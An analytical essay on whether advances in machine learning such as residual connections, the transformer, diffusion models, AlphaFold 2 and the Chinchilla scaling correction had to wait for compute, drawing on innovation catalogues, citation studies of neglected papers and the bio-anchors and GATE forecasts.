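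The 13 innovations without hardware figures are mostly the compute-intensive ones. Eight H100s running at a third of their peak speed deliver about 7 × 10^21 FLOP in a month, and ten of the 13 used more than that. The one that used the most, a method of training models to predict several tokens at once, would have taken those eight GPUs more than four years. Counting those ten as out of reach leaves 17 of the 36 innovations within reach, still about half.

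A cap of eight H100s can't show when the innovations became feasible, because 21 of the 36 are older than the chip. Fewer innovations fit the university budget of eight consumer cards for a month. It would have covered the published experiments for only five of the 27 compute-using innovations, including the transformer and AdamW, and for two of the nine that needed almost no FLOP. On this measure, the other 29 were beyond a university group when they appeared.

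As with the transformer, Barnett's totals leave out failed attempts, though researchers with less compute could have run smaller experiments. The totals also leave out the earlier research each paper built on and the later work of showing that an idea still helps in a large model, which often takes much more compute than the original tests.

The choice of models also introduces bias. The innovations of closed companies are missing, and developers tend to cite their own work (DeepSeek invented five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3). Ideas that looked bad in small tests and were never tried again are also missing, and some of them may have needed only a larger computer.

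### Ideas that help only in large models

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts innovations by how their benefits change with scale. It calls ideas compute-independent if they help about equally at every scale. Compute-dependent ideas, a strong form of scale-dependent improvement, bring little benefit or do harm in small training runs but help a great deal in large ones.

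The group classified seven ideas from published results. Three of the compute-dependent ones are changes to the transformer. In sparse attention, each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens. A mixture of experts, an idea that dates from 1991, divides part of the network into many sub-networks and runs only a few for each token. In multi-query attention, all the heads share one set of keys and values. The compute-independent ideas are layer normalization, FlashAttention and rotary embeddings, which mark a token's position by rotating its query and key.

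The Chicago group then trained small versions of GPT-2 on web text for 50,000 steps, with about 50 million parameters in one set of runs and 110 million in the other. They estimated each version's compute-equivalent gain from the number of steps it needed to reach the standard model's final loss.

| Idea | Class | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
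|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
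| Last three combined | Independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The three compute-independent ideas together cut the number of steps the smaller model needed from 50,000 to about 14,400, a 3.48-fold gain. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that AI could keep improving even if nobody had access to more compute. But the combined gain fell to 1.80 in the model with about twice as many parameters, so the benefit of these ideas depended on scale in this test.

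The evidence for the compute-dependent class is weaker. The two ideas the group tested did better in the larger model, as expected, but neither gain rose above 1, so the test did not reach the scale at which they should help. The reported figures also conflict. In the larger model, both ideas reached a lower loss than the standard version (3.535 and 3.418 against 3.542), so their gains should be at least 1 by the group's definition. If the losses are right, sparse attention was already helping at 110 million parameters.

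For large-scale evidence, the group used DeepSeek-V3. Its final training run took 2.79 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800s. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million, about 11 times as many, on the more powerful H100s and performed no better. DeepSeek's developers used low-precision arithmetic, a mixture of experts, and a form of attention that needs less memory. The group acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the effects of these techniques from each other or from differences in the chips and training data.

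US export controls limited the chips DeepSeek could buy, so its success shows that better methods can make up for some missing hardware. It is weaker evidence on whether a small laboratory can develop such methods. By Barnett's count, the published experiments on DeepSeek's attention method and those on its version of the mixture of experts each took more than 10^23 FLOP, at least about 3,000 times the compute used to develop the transformer.

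### Why small tests can mislabel an idea

A group that could train only the 50-million-parameter model would have dropped sparse attention, because at that size it nearly doubled the compute needed to reach a given loss. Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. The Chicago runs stopped at 50,000 steps, while fully training such a model takes about 600,000, so the results may favor methods that speed up early learning.

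Testing ideas separately also exaggerates their combined value. When Gundlach and colleagues separately tested the steps between the LSTM and the modern transformer, the gains multiplied to 21.7x, but making all the changes together gave a gain of 7.9x.

Tests sometimes miss an idea's main benefit. Multi-query attention hardly affects training, but it reduces the memory a trained model needs to generate text. In its inventor's 2019 test, it cut the time per token from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Developers adopted it slowly and valued it more as models grew and memory became the bottleneck.

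Josephson (2025), a co-author of the Chicago study, concluded from it in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent ideas account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain, so progress depends on having enough compute to find them. The published gains in the table give a lower share. Multiplied together, the gains from compute-dependent ideas come to between 670 and 3,850 times, and those from the other ideas to 2.8 times. The compute-dependent share is therefore 86 to 89% on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same.

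Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve, objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He pointed out that progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100 GPUs.

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support Davidson. Their final comparison of transformers and LSTMs of many sizes took three days on eight Nvidia V100s. Eight GTX 580s, the cards of late 2010, would have needed about a month. Researchers can therefore detect some scale-dependent improvements with modest compute if they compare trends over several sizes instead of results at one size. But they need both designs to make the comparison, and the transformer had not been invented in 2010.

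### Convolutional networks, 1989 to 2012

Convolutional networks had to wait for faster computers. Yann LeCun's 1989 network could read postal digits, and banks used its successors to read cheques in the 1990s, but the approach became dominant for recognizing ordinary photographs only after AlexNet in 2012. AlexNet's training run would have taken LeCun's workstation about 63,000 years. A thousand such workstations would have needed 63 years, so no budget could have produced AlexNet in 1989.

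A large laboratory could have trained AlexNet by about 2000 and a university group by late 2006, so a lack of compute accounts for 11 to 17 of the 23 years. The next obstacle was data. Fei-Fei Li's group collected the ImageNet photographs from the web and paid online workers to label them, mostly through a marketplace for small tasks that Amazon opened in 2005. The photographs for the ImageNet competition came out only in 2010.

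A 2013 experiment helps separate the effects of data and computing power. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University trained a network much like AlexNet on Caltech-101, a small collection of photographs, using 30 examples per category. It classified about 47% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 84% for the best earlier method. When they trained the same design on ImageNet first and retrained only its last layer on Caltech-101, it got 87% right, so the 40-point gain came from ImageNet. On the small photograph collections that researchers had in 2006, convolutional networks would have trailed their rivals even with faster computers.

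Data alone was not enough either, since the winners of the 2010 and 2011 competitions had the same kind of photographs and used hand-designed image features. Fast enough graphics cards were on sale by then, so the last two years went into other work, including dropout and software that used the cards well.

Better methods would also have reduced the compute needed. Gundlach and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurement of a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet between 2012 and 2019. A forty-fourth of the compute used to train AlexNet is about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP, which eight of Moravec's 1998 computers could have done in a month. But nobody knew those methods in 1998, and researchers used much faster machines to find them.

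### The Chinchilla correction, 2020 to 2022

The developer of a language model has to divide a compute budget between the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so for a fixed budget, a larger model means less text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into size, with N growing in proportion to C^0.73 for a compute budget C. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that N should grow in proportion to C^0.5, so that the model and the text grow at the same rate. They trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this.

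Hoffmann's group fitted a formula to the loss L:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The other terms shrink as the model and the amount of text grow, and the best division of compute between the two minimizes the sum of these terms. Gundlach and colleagues wrote both recommendations as formulas and calculated how much compute the newer one saves. Their formulas give these figures at three budgets.

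| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan's division | Chinchilla's division | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 270 million parameters, 6.2 billion tokens | 230 million, 7.3 billion | 1.0 |
| 10^21 | 7.7 billion parameters, 22 billion tokens | 1.8 billion, 91 billion | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion parameters, 43 billion tokens | 5.8 billion, 370 billion | 3.7 |

The two recommendations nearly coincide at 10^19 FLOP, about three times what Vaswani and colleagues estimated for training the base transformer, so nobody could have noticed an error at that scale. At the budget Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of 2023, following the older recommendation would have wasted almost three-quarters of the compute. Many developers may never have followed it exactly, so the actual waste is unknown.

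Barnett estimates that Hoffmann's group used 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP for the Chinchilla paper. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated that the group ran fewer than 500 experiments, so the average run used more than 2 × 10^20 FLOP. They also found errors in one of the group's three estimation methods, but the corrected version agreed with the other two. Eight RTX 3090s, the best consumer cards of 2020, would have needed about 35 years to do all these runs. A thousand of Nvidia's A100s, released the same year, would have needed about 12 days. The lag was therefore about two years for a large laboratory, and a university group could not have done the work at all.

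The cause of the original error makes this case fit the compute rule less neatly. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) traced much of the error to how Kaplan's group counted parameters. Kaplan's group left out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary and can make up most of a small model. The smallest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained has about 1.6 million parameters, nearly all of them in the table, while their largest has 29 million, with under half in the table. Leaving the table out makes small models look smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

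*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) describes reproducing Kaplan's result with models similar to the originals in size and compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that this work explained the discrepancy by the compute used by the last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and how the training procedure was tuned at each size. A careful group could have fixed all three without very large models. Large runs made the error expensive enough to look for, but may not have been needed to find it.

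### What share of advances waited for compute

By a count of ideas, about half had to wait for compute, but the estimate varies widely with the standard used. In Barnett's catalogue, 19 of the 36 innovations needed more compute than eight H100s provide in a month. The share falls to 22% if researchers could have shown the value of the compute-heavy ones with smaller experiments, because then only the eight methods for spreading large runs over many chips clearly had to wait. It rises to 81% if the standard is a university group's budget at the time of publication.

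Weighting ideas by their effect does not narrow the range. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that changes between 2012 and 2023 made language-model training 3,360 times as efficient at 2023 levels of compute. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7 and everything else 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total gain, with 72% from the transformer and 16% from the Chinchilla correction. The Chinchilla correction more clearly waited for compute, but the transformer appeared six or more years after a university group could have trained it.

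These estimates are uncertain. If the gap between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents were a quarter smaller, the total would fall from 3,360 to 485, and if it were a quarter larger, the total would rise to 35,860. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used published results to estimate the transformer's gain at 7.2, with a range of 3.3 to 46. That gain is only about 20% of all the gains from better methods over nine years. Estimates for the mixture of experts run from 2, the figure Gundlach and colleagues use, to the Chicago group's 7 to 11.

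These estimates mostly leave out better training text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers measure as progress in methods may come from data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that compared the changes in model design from GPT-2 to a recent open model with the changes in training text from 2019 to 2025. On a simple reading, better text explains most of the progress from 2019 to 2024, though the article calls that reading naive. Better text does not fit the compute rule easily, because some of it needed only patient filtering and some needed classifiers built with large models.

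A reasonable estimate is therefore that about half of the advances in language-model training had to wait for compute, but a fifth or four-fifths would also fit the evidence. The catalogue covers only ideas still used in the language models of 2024, so the share could be quite different for image generation or protein structure prediction.

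## What was missing in each case

The table compares the four main cases. The feasible dates assume a month of computing on eight consumer graphics cards (a university group) or a thousand processors (a large laboratory). The last column lists the university group's lag first, then the large laboratory's.

| Case | University group | Large laboratory | Core idea first published | Working version | Lag |
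|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual connections | End of 2010 | About 2002 | 1991 across time steps, May 2015 across layers | December 2015 | 5 and 13 years |
| Transformer | End of 2010 | About 2001 | 1991 as fast weights, 2014 as attention in translation | June 2017 | 6½ and 16 years |
| Diffusion models | End of 2010 | About 2002 | March 2015 | June 2020 | 9½ and 18 years |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2016 for a short run, after 2020 for the full one | 2012, or 2016 counting memory | 1990s for the clues in related sequences | December 2020 | 4 years or none, and 4 to 8 years |

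The laboratory dates for the first three cases are the least certain, because they depend on a thousand ordinary processors sharing the work perfectly. A threefold error in the compute would shift the university dates by about three years, which would shorten the first three lags but not eliminate any.

Under the *Anna Karenina* principle, which *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) applies to computer science, an undertaking fails if any one of its requirements is missing. Seven requirements besides compute could have been missing here. In the next table, "much" means that a missing requirement explains a large part of the delay, "some" that it explains a year or two, and "little" that it explains almost none. These ratings are judgements, and two causes can explain the same years of delay.

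| What was missing | Residual connections | Transformer | Diffusion models | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Little | Little | Little | Some |
| Companion ideas | Some | Much | Some | Much |
| Software | Some | Some | Little | Little |
| Compute for the search | Little | Little | Little | Much, for universities |
| Researchers not busy with a rival method | Some | Much | Much | Some |
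| Anyone who needed the solution | Much | Some | Little | Little |
| An institution able to assemble the team | Little | Little | Little | Much, for universities |

### Data

In 2016, the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross proposed that a lack of data had limited AI more than a lack of algorithms. His *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published by Edge, gives the age of the main algorithm and the main dataset at the time of each of six well-publicised advances.

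| Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies photographs, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

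When the breakthroughs came, the algorithms were on average about 18 years old and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross suggested that old papers may already contain the algorithms for future breakthroughs, and that someone still needs to assemble the right data.

Six cases picked by one person are weak evidence, and the averages depend on choices he made within each case. He dated GoogLeNet's method to the convolutional network of 1989. Dating it to AlexNet in 2012 would cut that delay to two years and the average to 14. He also left out compute. If computers double in speed every two years, they become about 500 times faster in 18 years, so an algorithm held back by hardware would show the same long delay as one held back by data. People also often build a dataset because they think an advance is close, which makes the dataset look recent whatever the obstacle was.

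Most of the four main cases don't repeat his pattern. CIFAR-10 was six years old when Kaiming He and colleagues tested residual connections on it, and eleven when the Berkeley group trained its diffusion model on it. The transformer learned from the same kind of translated sentences as the recurrent systems it beat, and phrase-based systems had used such data for years before that. Only AlphaFold 2 had to wait for data. The related protein sequences it needed became plentiful around 2016, and it still came four years later.

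Wissner-Gross also thought that existing algorithms and hardware might let machines pass standardised examinations or write long compositions at a human level within a few years, given the right text. The programs that eventually did so were transformers, which had not yet been invented, and training them took far more compute than anyone had used when he wrote. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* later took a similar view, attributing all four of the big breakthroughs in language models to new sources of data. New text has mattered for language models, but it cannot explain why the transformer beat its rivals in 2017.

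### Companion ideas

The delays look much shorter when measured from the last important idea that each breakthrough was combined with. Residual connections appeared ten months after batch normalization, and the transformer about a year after layer normalization. AlphaFold 2 came three and a half years after the transformer and almost three years after the first networks that handle rotations consistently. Diffusion is the exception, because nearly all the parts of the 2020 network had been published by the end of 2016, three and a half years earlier.

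This explanation is only partial, because it leaves open why the missing methods themselves came late. Adam, batch normalization and residual connections take very little arithmetic, so a shortage of compute does not explain why they arrived in 2014 and 2015 rather than in 2010. The newest ingredient of a method can also look essential in hindsight when it was not. Highway networks, for example, worked without batch normalization.

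The cases also depend on one another. The transformer has a residual connection around every step, the 2020 diffusion network used both residual connections and self-attention, and AlphaFold 2 took attention from language processing. If someone had found residual connections in 2010, the other advances might also have come sooner, so the four lags count as fewer than four independent pieces of evidence.

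### Software and the hardware lottery

Changing a network's design also changes its backward pass. Automatic differentiation software works out the new backward pass from the program for the forward pass. Without it, researchers have to derive and program the gradient for each variant by hand, which can take days and easily leads to mistakes.

Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly worked in LISP and Prolog, languages that suit logical rules. Hooker writes that nobody had a convenient language for neural networks until Matlab in 1992, and that better tools began to appear only in the 2000s, with the libraries Lush and Torch in 2002. Theano, which a group in Montreal presented in 2010, combined automatic differentiation with support for graphics cards. A student at the end of 2010 therefore had usable but very new tools. Software that could use several GPUs remained uncommon until 2014.

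That may account for the first two to four years of the university lags, but it explains little of the delay after that. Kaiming He and colleagues pointed out that anyone could build their network with common libraries such as Caffe, without changing the training procedure. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published their diffusion code with their paper, so for five years anyone could have started from a working program.

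Hooker says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the backward pass by 1963, found it again in 1976 and 1988, and had convolutional networks by 1982, but most of the field took deep networks seriously only three decades later. Ordinary processors fetch data from memory through a single channel, and the large matrix multiplications in a neural network overload it. Specialised neural-network chips of the 1980s and 1990s had too few customers to pay for their development. Graphics cards, which people bought to play video games, happened to solve the problem.

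To show the size of the mismatch, Hooker compares a 2012 Google system that used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats with a 2013 system that did the same task on two cores and four GPUs. The comparison suggests that the laboratory dates of 2001 and 2002 are too early, because counting FLOP ignores the difference between the two kinds of chip. But Hooker overstates the problem when she writes that it was impossible to train networks of several layers on ordinary processors, since LeCun's group did it on a small scale in 1989, in three days.

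The hardware lottery fits the long wait before 2010 better than the later delays. Residual networks, transformers, diffusion models and AlphaFold 2 all consist mainly of operations that GPUs do well, so the hardware favored them as soon as researchers adopted GPUs. The transformer beat the LSTM partly because the LSTM couldn't keep GPUs busy. The ideas that the lottery does delay may be ones that few people have heard of. Hooker mentions capsule networks, a 2017 design for image recognition that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. She concedes that it is hard to tell whether such an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

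### Compute for the search

The compute needed for development matters in only one of the four cases. A hundred training runs of the 110-layer CIFAR-10 network would have taken eight GTX 580s less than four days, so a university group could have searched widely for something like the residual connection in 2010. The diffusion search also needed only modest compute.

The transformer's lag depends on how strictly one applies the one-month budget. Eight GTX 980 Tis could have done in one month all the runs that Barnett counted, which moves the feasible date to mid-2015 and cuts the lag to two years. But the cards of 2010 would have needed four months, and a research project usually lasts longer than that, so a group using them would have lost perhaps half a year.

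AlphaFold 2 is different because in 2016 the search was beyond university groups but within reach of a large company. This explains why universities didn't develop it earlier, but not why no drug or technology company did so before DeepMind.

### Rival methods, need and organisation

Most researchers follow the method that currently works best, which is sensible for each of them but can leave a better method unexplored. The dominant methods were recurrent networks in translation and GANs in image generation. appliedAI's *Denoising diffusion and score based generative models* gives a reason why the few people outside the mainstream did not join forces sooner. Song and Ermon trained by score matching and generated images by Langevin dynamics, while the diffusion group trained on a likelihood bound and generated images with a learned decoder, so the two methods seemed related only on the surface.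 In 2020, the Berkeley group showed that the two methods' training objectives were nearly the same.

Residual connections also lacked people working on the problem, but here the reason was that few people had it yet. Kaiming He and colleagues could cite only two earlier reports that extra layers raised the training error, and one of them was the highway network paper of the same year. Once the need arose, two solutions followed within about a year. The same was true to a lesser extent of the transformer, since recurrence became a serious computational burden only in systems as large as Google's.

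A lack of demand does not explain the other two delays. Biologists had wanted to predict protein structures for decades and held regular prediction contests. Many people wanted programs that generate pictures, and GANs partly met that demand.

Organisation mattered only for AlphaFold 2. Four people wrote the residual network paper, eight wrote the transformer paper and three wrote the 2020 diffusion paper. Groups of that size exist in every large computer science department. AlphaFold 2 required a larger team of experienced engineers and biologists working together for years. AlQuraishi convincingly explains why universities struggled to provide one, but his reasons don't apply to the drug companies, which could have hired such a team.

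### Ideas nobody had and ideas nobody used

A breakthrough can come late because nobody has thought of the method, or because nobody followed it up after it was published. Diffusion is the clearest case of neglect. Quanta Magazine describes the 2015 model as lying dormant until two graduate students took it further. But neglect explains only the second half of the university lag, because nobody had proposed the method before 2015. The 2015 model also made poor pictures, so people overlooked a promising idea that still needed work.

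AlphaFold 2 belongs mostly to the other group. Its ingredients were in print, but nobody had published a network that used attention all the way from the sequence alignment to atomic positions. Residual connections and the transformer are mixed cases. Thousands of researchers used the additive path inside LSTMs every day, but nobody is known to have carried it across the layers of a very deep network before 2015. The 1991 version of attention was in the literature, but it came from a different research tradition with its own notation, and the algebra linking it to the transformer was not published until 2021. Someone could have read the 1991 report in 2014 without seeing its use for translation.

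In an older example, Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer, the analytical engine, in 1837, but no workshop could make its parts precisely enough. Hooker notes that modern computers did not develop continuously from his design, and that their inventors rediscovered its main concepts a century later.

### How often science neglects good papers

Researchers who study citations call a paper that few people cite for years, and many people cite later, a sleeping beauty. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) describes a way to measure this for 22 million papers. Write c_t for the number of citations a paper receives in year t after publication, and m for the year in which citations peak. A straight line from the first year's count to the peak shows how citations would have grown at a steady pace, and the beauty coefficient B adds up how far the real counts fall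 below that line:

B = sum over t from 0 to m of (c_0 + (c_m − c_0) × t / m − c_t) / max(1, c_t)

A paper with no citations in its first four years and eight in the fifth has B = 0 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 0 = 12. A paper whose citations peak in its first year has B = 0.

The scores show no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. At the high end, a 1958 recipe for oxidising graphite scored 10,769. Its citations rose sharply in 2007, after physicists became interested in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data rose sharply in 2002. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from other fields, so these papers typically become widely cited when another discipline finds a use for them.

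Citations are an imperfect measure of neglect. Statisticians used Pearson's method, now called principal component analysis, for much of the twentieth century without citing his paper. Estimates of how common neglect is also depend heavily on the threshold for calling a paper neglected. *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets* cites an earlier count of 1.3 papers in 10,000 that readers neglected at first and cited heavily later. The 2015 diffusion paper would probably not meet a standard that strict, since specialists such as Huszar noticed it at once.

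*Delayed Recognition* lists eight proposed causes of neglect, including too much literature, poor writing, weak promotion, the authors' low status and conflict with accepted theory. None of the eight is a missing tool or dataset. The usual causes fit diffusion badly too, since Sohl-Dickstein's group promoted its work and released its code. Researchers neglected diffusion because a better method of generating pictures already seemed to exist.

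Some neglected ideas are never rediscovered. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* reports that the chance of rediscovering a paper that has been almost entirely ignored falls rapidly with time. Any collection of delayed breakthroughs, including the four cases here, therefore contains only the ideas that were rediscovered. Others that would run on today's computers, or on those of 2010, may still be overlooked.

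### Simultaneous discovery

The opposite view is that ideas arrive when their parts exist, whoever is working at the time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed inventions that several people had made independently, 148 by the count in AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. At least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly 2010).

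In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist of science Robert Merton argues that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his stronger hypothesis from two years earlier that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so only those made once need explaining. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, reaches a similar conclusion from surveys of hundreds of technologies and adds that true single inventions often came from laboratory accidents.

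Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* points out that lists of examples cannot show how often it happens. In a 1966 survey of almost 2,000 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project, which suggests a chance of about 2.5% over a whole project. A later study of structural biology, using Protein Data Bank records, found that more than one team had worked independently on 2.9% of proteins. If the chance of independent discovery is a constant 2 to 3% a year, an idea that its discoverer drops has a 54 to 67% chance of remaining unpublished for another twenty years.

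Clancy's historical evidence supports the same conclusion. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked in near isolation from each other, and some results stayed unknown on one side for decades. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when a Soviet colleague told him that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such questions. Mathematics needs little equipment, so hardware could not have caused that delay.

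Major inventions look different. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* covers about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970. Of these, 105 had more than one independent effort, and 72 (38%) had more than one success or near-success. Sorting them involved many judgement calls, and historians document failed rivals better for famous inventions. Still, the gap between 38% and 3% is too wide for classification alone to explain. The most likely reason is Merton's second condition, since many people work on a problem they already know is important and few work on the rest.

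Three of the four AI cases had something close to a second discoverer. Srivastava's group and Kaiming He's team published skip connections for very deep networks seven months apart. Several groups were trying to replace recurrence when the transformer appeared. Song and Ermon rederived much of the diffusion method in 2019 without knowing of the 2015 paper.

In the first pair, one discovery came about four and a half years after the end of 2010, and the other followed within seven months. If the idea had been equally likely to occur to someone in any month after 2010, the first wait would suggest a rate of one discovery per four and a half years, and the chance of a second within seven months would be only about 12%. So the idea probably became easier to find shortly before 2015. That agrees with the explanations based on need and companion ideas, though a single pair is weak evidence, and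 the Microsoft team had seen the highway paper by the time it published.

No other group independently discovered AlphaFold 2's method, although the problem was famous and rival groups had access to most of the same data. By Merton's reasoning, this is the case that needs a special explanation, and DeepMind's team and computers provide one. Nobody can tell how long the other groups would have needed, because the strongest of them began building on DeepMind's method as soon as they heard it described.

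## What the delays mean for forecasts based on compute

A compute-gated forecast predicts that an ability will arrive in the year when enough compute for it becomes available. Residual connections, the transformer and diffusion models all appeared years after the hardware that could run them, so such a forecast made in 2010 would have predicted each of them too early. How serious this error is depends on how forecasters treat new methods and how much uncertainty they already allow for.

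### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, produced the best-known modern forecast based on compute in 2020. She wanted to predict when transformative AI would arrive, which she defined as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, so that it doubles in two and a half years instead of 25. She released the forecast with a short post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), in which she warned that its estimates were "very much in flux".

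Cotra's forecast begins by estimating the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, using the human brain as a guide. In the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), she put the brain's speed at about 10^15 FLOP per second, reasoning that each connection between nerve cells fires about once a second and does one to ten operations each time. She assumed a model about ten times the size of a brain because, although it could be somewhat less capable than a person, engineers usually build things less efficiently than evolution does.

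The amount of training such a model would need is much harder to estimate. Cotra used six estimates, which she called anchors. Three depend on the horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped. The table uses the figures in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*.

| Anchor | What it is based on | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's arithmetic from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
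| Short horizon | A brain-scale network, up to 17 minutes of experience per example | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-scale network, 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-scale network, 12 days to 32 years per example | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | The arithmetic of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

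The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six are too low.

The second half of the forecast is an estimate of when someone could pay for the training. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky estimated that it would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than the world's total wealth, so the date depends on how fast the cost falls. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years until it had dropped a millionfold, and that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the output of the largest economy. Together, these assumptions gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052.

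Cotra's calculation accounts for new methods only as a steady halving of the compute required. She knew that a breakthrough might also make an impossible training run feasible, but she based her rate on incremental gains. Her main source was OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers can't yet aim at it directly, as they could with AlexNet's score.

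Karnofsky explicitly assumed that transformative AI would probably follow if someone could pay for the compute. He accepted that it might also need breakthroughs, but argued that the forecast would be too early only if those breakthroughs were beyond what scientists could achieve in the coming decades. The delays in the four cases ranged from about four to 18 years, which is mostly compatible with a forecast spanning decades but fits poorly with one for the next ten years.

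### How the forecast fared

Scott Alexander, a blogger who had reviewed Cotra's forecast in 2022, reassessed it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026). He thinks the general approach held up, because AI has improved in step with compute and Cotra's estimates of spending and chip prices were close. But he no longer finds her date in the 2050s plausible, and Cotra had moved it to 2040 by 2022.

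Alexander traces most of the error to the rate at which methods improve. Cotra assumed training would become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI later put the gain at 200%. Effective compute, the usual way to combine methods and hardware, is the amount of compute older methods would have needed to do the same job. It grows by a factor of 3.6 a year under Cotra's assumptions and 10.7 under Epoch AI's figures.

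A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Reaching the 3 × 10^34 of the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^11 times as much. At 3.6 times a year this takes

ln(3 × 10^11) / ln(3.6) = 26.4 / 1.28 = 21 years

which gives 2041. At 10.7 times a year it takes 11 years, which gives 2031. Cotra's actual dates were later because her growth rates slow down as spending reaches its limit. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the forecast, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, gave 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into it in 2025, the date became 2030.

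Nobody can yet check the arrival date, so Alexander judges Cotra's forecast by its growth rates. He thinks the episode supports smooth extrapolation, provided the rates are right. But Cotra was most wrong about the rate for new methods, which she said she had spent the least time on. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had criticised her for assigning fixed values to quantities like this, which made the forecast look more certain than it was.

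### GATE

Later forecasters made progress in methods depend on how much people spend on finding them. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy, investment pays for chips and research, research makes both hardware and software more efficient, and the resulting effective compute automates a growing share of human work. Software efficiency S is the number of older-method FLOP that one FLOP is now worth, and it follows the rule

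growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

Here, I is the spending on software research. The parameters θ and λ determine how much it achieves, and a positive φ means that improvements become harder to find as software gets better.

If φ and λ are both 1, the same spending produces half the growth rate once software is twice as efficient, and doubling the spending restores it. Efficiency therefore rises along a smooth curve as long as spending keeps up. The rule cannot represent a seven-year wait for someone to think of removing recurrence, followed by a sudden 26-fold gain in efficiency.

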